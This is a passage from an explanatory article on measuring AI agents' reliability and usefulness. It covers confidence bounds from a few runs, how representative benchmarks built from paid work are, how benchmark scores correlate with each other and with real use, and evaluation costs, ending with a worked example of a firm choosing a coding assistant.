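One success says very little about reliability. An agent that succeeds only 5% of the time will still succeed on one first attempt in twenty. After n successes in n independent attempts, the lowest success rate that the results don't rule out, at 95% confidence, is

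$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

If an agent succeeds in every run, the 95% lower confidence bound on its success rate is 5% after one run, 55% after five and 74% after ten. Showing a success rate of at least 90% would take 29 successes in a row, which would cost about $29,000 if each run cost as much as the first. The runs would also need to cover varied apps, since success with 29 breathing exercise apps would be little evidence of success with games or banking apps.

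Single runs also cannot rank agents reliably. Suppose agent A succeeds 80% of the time and agent B 40%. If each tries once, A alone succeeds in 48% of comparisons, so the comparison identifies the better agent less than half the time. B alone succeeds in 8%, and both get the same result in the other 44%.

Kapoor and colleagues spent about eight hours on the set-up and fixed faults found in two dry runs before the main attempt. This preparation is sensible for finding out what an agent can do under good conditions, but a user who installs the same agent without it may get worse results. Apple raised no serious objections, so the trial didn't test whether the agent could respond to a rejection.

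### Whether paid or live work is realistic by definition

A test made from jobs that clients paid for is not necessarily realistic, because its builders choose which jobs to include and rewrite them before giving them to an agent.

Mazeika and colleagues asked freelancers for missing material, put every brief under the same three headings and required the brief and files to contain everything needed. They also told the agents, "Do not ask any questions." A real client's first message is often less complete, but a freelancer can reply to it, show a draft and find out what the client dislikes. The complete brief makes the test easier than a real job, but the ban on questions makes it harder when the work depends on taste, and readers can't tell from the score which effect is larger.

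Patwardhan and colleagues measured part of the first effect by cutting GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find data in the files. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Some of the removed details, such as the format the client wanted, may have been impossible to guess, and a good professional would have asked about them.

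The human results are also selected. Mazeika and colleagues kept only projects that the freelancer had completed successfully, so the human success rate is 100% by construction. Freelancers sometimes misunderstand a brief or deliver unusable files, so an automation rate of 41.3% doesn't mean that an agent is 41.3% as reliable as a typical freelancer.

Tests taken from real work tend to leave out work that is hard to grade. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, the freelance marketplace that supplied most of its projects. It leaves out tutoring and project management, which depend on other people, and search-engine marketing, whose results take time to appear. It also leaves out most writing because AI could already do much of it, so the omissions don't all favour the agents. If all 64 categories counted equally and Fable 5.2's score held for the 23 covered, its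 success rate over the whole market could be anywhere from 15% to 79%, depending on how it did in the other 41.

Requiring automatic scoring can change the job being tested. Sun and colleagues would reject designing a role-playing game with monsters as a task, since code can't judge whether the game is good. They would accept rebuilding an existing game, because a program can play both versions with the same moves and compare the results. Rebuilding a game keeps the real software and much of the technical work, but leaves out deciding what would be fun to play.

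Live services avoid some of these problems, since the researchers didn't have to simulate Apple's forms or reviewers. But they chose a simple app, supplied the accounts and told the agent it was taking part in an evaluation. The app's sound switch was broken, but this drew no customer complaints and the app wasn't one that any business depended on.

Employers can bring a test closer to their own conditions by giving agents work they need done. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI. None met the organisation's standard for its employees, not even Fable 5.2, which had completed 41.3% of the freelance projects. Epoch AI knows what it wants from its staff better than an evaluator can guess what a reasonable client would want, but an employer with different work and standards could reach the opposite verdict.

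## Whether the three kinds of test agree, and what each costs

Epoch AI could judge models on its own work because its staff were available to grade the results. Most buyers start from published scores on cheaper tests. Those scores are useful if a model that does well on fixed questions also does well in a testbed and on real requests. This is usually true across a wide range of models, but much less reliably so among the few best.

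### Agreement across many models

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, compared 12 tests on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, including fixed science questions (GPQA Diamond), interactive tests (τ²-Bench and Terminal-Bench) and a version of GDPval. Zhu found 96 configurations (one model at one setting, such as high reasoning effort) with scores on all 12. The average rank correlation between two tests was 0.79, and every pair correlated positively.

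The average of a model's other 11 scores also predicted 77% of the variation on four work-like tests, including GDPval. But those 11 scores always included the other three work-like tests, so scores on fixed questions alone might predict less of the variation.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Scores on five cheap tests predicted a model's remaining scores with a median error of 4.55 points. The top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified were only 3.6 points apart, so predictions this rough can be used to tell a strong coding model from a weak one, but not to rank the leaders.

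Other studies compare particular tests. *AgentVQA* (2026) compares fixed questions about images with SpatialWorld, an interactive test. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) compares GPQA Diamond with SWE-bench Verified, which has a fixed task list but lets agents work in the code. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) predicts agents' scores from 100 questions selected from cheap benchmarks. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) compares generated tests for particular occupations with GDPval. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) compares a capability scale built from many benchmarks with LMArena, a website where people vote between two models' replies.

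| Comparison | Models | Correlation | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and interactive spatial tasks (*AgentVQA*) | 12 | 0.90 | 0.66 to 0.97 |
| Fixed and interactive versions of InteractiveWorld | 8 | 0.78 | 0.17 to 0.96 |
| GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified (*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*) | 34 | 0.72 | 0.51 to 0.85 |
| Benchmark scale and LMArena votes (*The Price of Intelligence*) | 69 | 0.70 | 0.56 to 0.80 |
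| 100 chosen questions and SWE-bench Verified (Song and colleagues) | 14 | 0.67 | 0.22 to 0.89 |
| Occupation tests and GDPval (*Economic Evaluations of Language Models*) | About 10 | 0.67 on average | Not calculated |

The ranges come from a standard approximation that treats the models as independent. Models from one company resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Correlations based on a handful of models can change greatly when more models are added. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), one measure from a safety benchmark had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU for the first nine models and 0.16 for 20. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) found no agreement between dialogue games and BrowseComp, a web-search test, but it had only five models, and one of them caused much of the disagreement in its comparisons. *APTBench* (2025) reports mostly negative correlations between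 general tests and agent tests. Negative correlations can arise when the models are few or very similar, so they don't necessarily mean that the two skills conflict.

### Why agreement fades among the best models

Suppose a model's score on each of two tests is its general ability plus a part specific to that test. If general ability has a standard deviation of S across the models, and each specific part has a standard deviation of e and is independent of everything else, the correlation between the tests is

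$$r = \frac{S^2}{S^2 + e^2}$$

If e is 5 points, r is 225/250, or 0.90, for a mixed group of models with S = 15, and 9/34, or 0.26, for a group of leading models with S = 3. The tests are the same in both cases, and only the spread of the models differs. Running more tasks reduces the part of e that is due to chance, but not the part that reflects real differences between the skills.

The correlation between two benchmarks can change sign depending on which models are compared. *BenchScope* reports a correlation of about +0.5 between MATH, a set of competition problems, and the reasoning benchmark MuSR across models of very different sizes. Among 111 models with 14 to 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the correlation was −0.68. Someone choosing among models of that size would find that those with higher MATH scores tended to do worse on MuSR.

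Release dates also widen the range, since newer models tend to be better at everything. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half the variation in the main factor behind the 12 tests. Adjusting for date lowered that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the estimates are uncertain enough that the true drop could be zero. The correlation of 0.79 may not hold for a buyer comparing two models from the same month.

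Tests based on real requests also don't separate the best models well. In *RubberDuckBench*, Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models questions taken from programmers' comments on GitHub. The top three models did not score significantly higher than the next nine.

Rankings may differ even between two parts of the same test. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) discusses a competition for industrial agents that ranked entries on public tasks and then on hidden ones. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.69 for 20 entries in planning and −0.13 for 13 entries in execution. The execution figure has a 95% range from −0.64 to 0.45, so it is weak evidence for or against agreement between the two rankings.

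A cheap test may also predict the results of an expensive one without measuring the same ability. Song and colleagues chose their 100 questions by how well they predicted other models' results. Of the 100 chosen to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified, a text-only coding test, 65 involved images. The image questions happened to separate the models well, but a developer could raise a model's predicted coding score by improving only its handling of images. The method put about one in five pairs of models in the wrong order on that benchmark.

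### Recent models on all three kinds of test

Few models have published scores on all three kinds of test under matching conditions. The first two columns come from InteractiveWorld. Each K-Bench figure is the average of the scores from the two judges that were not scoring themselves or their closest rival.

| Model | Fixed questions | Interactive tasks | Deployment-derived or paid work |
|---|---|---|---|
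| Claude Fable 5.1 | 61.7% | 41.7% | Remote Labor Index: 17.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.3% | 30.8% | K-Bench: 8.1 out of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 54.2% | 33.3% | K-Bench: 8.2 out of 10 |

These figures can't show whether the three kinds of test agree about these models. Only Sol and Opus 5 can be compared in every column. Sol leads by five tasks out of 120 on the fixed questions, and Opus 5 leads by three on the interactive ones, but both gaps could easily be due to chance. Fable's 17.9% can't be compared with the K-Bench scores, which measure different work on a different scale. The last column also covers science or freelance projects rather than household and workplace help, and the models may have run with different reasoning effort and tools.

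### Whether scores predict results in use

On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5, three days after its release. Access returned on 1 July. Hua (2026) used the interruption as a natural experiment in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*. Most Fable users moved to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with Fable's 80.0%.

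Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable and compared them with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable. Hua measured the merge rate, the share of proposed code changes that became part of a project within seven days. Subtracting the second group's change in merge rate over time from the first group's removes the effect of anything that affected both groups, such as a holiday.

Access to Fable raised the merge rate by 1.4 points (95% range −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also studied five ordinary upgrades, in which the newer model scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. With these upgrades, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). Across six upgrades, developers who switched merged 2.4% more changes per week than those who didn't (−4.9% to +10.2%).

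However, the merge rate had little room to rise, because Fable's future users were already merging 92.7% of their changes before its release. In a sample of 2,019 changes, the developer who wrote the change had also merged it in 95% of cases, so a merge mostly shows that a developer considered the work finished. A better model could save time or write cleaner code without affecting the merge rate. After access returned, only 26.9% of the group's changes named Fable, which would dilute any benefit. The study is good evidence that an 11-point lead on a benchmark need not bring a similar rise in accepted work, but weak evidence that the better model didn't help.

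Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, randomly assigned conversations with the coding agent OpenHands to different models and invited users to give ratings of one to five stars. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven benchmarks, but users preferred Sonnet on four of the seven matching types of task. For writing programs from scratch, GPT-5 scored 19 points higher than Sonnet on the benchmark, but users rated it 17.9% lower.

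Users rated only about 5% of sessions, and some types of task had as few as 35 ratings, so the results for individual types are uncertain. Benchmark results matched user ratings more closely for an earlier upgrade, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4, with a correlation of 0.66 across the seven types.

The bank-support trial by Stoianov and colleagues showed that a test built from a product's own records can also fail. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) lists 24 systems that scored well but proved much less useful than their scores suggested. It includes only cases where score and usefulness diverged, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

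Neither Hua nor Chen and colleagues measured user retention, so their studies provide no evidence that any of the three kinds of test predicts it. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index use expert acceptance as their score. To show that these scores predict acceptance in practice, someone would have to compare them with later clients' decisions.

### Scores and the cost of reaching them

In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024; journal version 2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues argued that researchers can't compare agents' accuracy without controlling for cost, because anyone can raise accuracy by paying for more attempts. They cited AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, which solved almost no problems with a single try but more than 30% with a million tries.

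One comparison of agents' accuracy and cost used HumanEval, 164 short programming problems that come with example tests. Several published agents used elaborate methods to debug or reflect on their code. The simplest alternative was to call the model again, up to five times, whenever its code failed the example tests. A variant called "warming", which also raised the temperature with each try, was about as accurate as the best published agent. Two of these agents cost over 50% more than warming, and a third cost over 50 times as much. Without the simple alternatives, readers would have credited the elaborate methods with gains that may have come from retrying.

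The same paper separates two groups that need different tests. Researchers developing models want to know which changes to the data or design work. Dollar prices are a poor measure for this group because they fall over time and large companies can offer lower ones, but researchers can control for computing power instead. People building applications pay the current price, so that is the right measure for them, and substitutes can mislead. Mistral, a French AI company, used the number of active parameters as a stand-in for cost. By that measure, its Mixtral 8x7B cost about the same as Llama 2 13B, but one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral.

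Cost figures have since become more common. Kapoor and colleagues record the cost of each run in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and *AstaBench* (2025), a suite for science agents, converts logged model use into dollar costs that stay comparable over time. But published costs can be badly wrong. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found that costs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard differed from standardised estimates by up to 11.7 times. Buyers should recalculate costs from the number of tokens used and the prices they pay.

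### Building, running, judging and updating

Running an agent on a task costs far more than asking a model a question. Song and colleagues estimate that Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs about 0.9 cents per GPQA question and $1.19 per SWE-bench Verified task, or about $595 for all 500 tasks. By the formula given earlier, detecting a 2-point difference between two agents takes about nine runs of each, which would cost about $10,700 at that price. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass over SWE-bench Multimodal, where coding tasks include images, cost over $2,200 for the most expensive of three models. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard at about $800.

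Human labor accounts for much of the expense of tests based on paid work. One round of expert comparisons on GDPval's 220 graded tasks takes more than 220 hours per model. The Remote Labor Index needs three evaluators for each result, in addition to the cost of the projects. Code can judge a testbed's results at almost no cost, but writing reliable checks takes skilled work.

Fixed questions are the easiest to update. Agent benchmarks also need repairs, which took 404 hours for SWE-Bench Pro. Test sets drawn from deployed applications need new records, new privacy checks and sometimes new consent.

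*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) released only three of its 70 spreadsheet tasks written by professionals, to limit contamination. The best of 20 configurations, Gemini 4 Argon, met every criterion in 38.3% of attempts, so models still have plenty of room to improve.

| | Fixed problem set | Interactive testbed | Deployment-derived problem set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | High, since every system gets the same input | High over the environment, lower over the path each agent takes | Low over which problems arise, higher once builders reconstruct them |
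| Replicability | Easiest, if the model and settings stay available | Requires the same harness, simulated user and limits | Good for published tasks, poor for private records |
| Extensibility | Easy: add a question and an answer | Harder, but others can vary conditions as well as tasks | Limited to groups with access to suitable records |
| Match to real use | Often unknown | Includes the consequences of actions, but authors usually invent the task mix | Closest to one product's users, minus whatever the filters remove |
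| Exposure to contamination | High once public | High for public tasks, lower if the environment varies | Lower for recent or private records |
| Cost | Cents per question | Often a dollar or more per task | Highest to prepare, and often to judge |

### A firm chooses a coding assistant

Suppose a firm with 50 engineers wants to choose a coding assistant. It can start with the cheapest evidence and spend more as it narrows the list of candidates.

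1. The firm counts what its engineers ask for. If they mostly want code reviews, a benchmark of bug fixes has little bearing on the choice.
2. Published fixed tests answer the question "Which assistants are clearly too weak?" The firm drops those far behind on several current tests and ignores gaps of a few points.
3. A testbed shows how an assistant behaves when things go wrong. The firm runs the remaining assistants in an isolated copy of its systems, with vague requests and failing tools, and reads the logs for dangerous actions such as deleting data.
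4. A private set of 100 past requests shows whether an assistant can do this firm's work. Engineers grade the results without knowing which assistant produced them.
5. A trial shows whether the assistant saves time and money. The firm assigns each new task to one of two finalists at random and records the cost, the time spent on review and whether someone other than the author accepts the code.

Say assistant A costs $1.20 per attempt and produces acceptable code 60% of the time, while B costs $4.00 and succeeds 66% of the time. If engineers retry until they accept the result, and attempts are independent, the average cost of an accepted change is

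$$\frac{\text{price per attempt} + \text{cost of review}}{\text{success rate}}$$

| Review time per attempt, at $80 an hour | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | $35.33 | $36.36 |
| 30 minutes | $68.67 | $66.67 |

B becomes the cheaper choice when review takes about 20 minutes, and the firm can learn how long review actually takes only from its own engineers. If B's code is also quicker to review, B would become cheaper sooner.

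The private set is too small to show whether the 6-point difference between the assistants is real. With 100 tasks each, the difference has a standard error of about 7 points if the results are independent. Detecting a difference of this size with 80% probability would take about 1,000 tasks per assistant. If each engineer brings ten tasks a week, the trial would reach that number in four weeks and cost about $5,200 in model use.

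Preparing the private set could cost more than that. At two hours per task, it takes 200 hours, or $16,000. For a single decision, the firm may do better with a smaller private set and a longer trial. The full set is worth the money if the firm reuses it for each new model, and it lets the firm catch a bad assistant before it touches live code.
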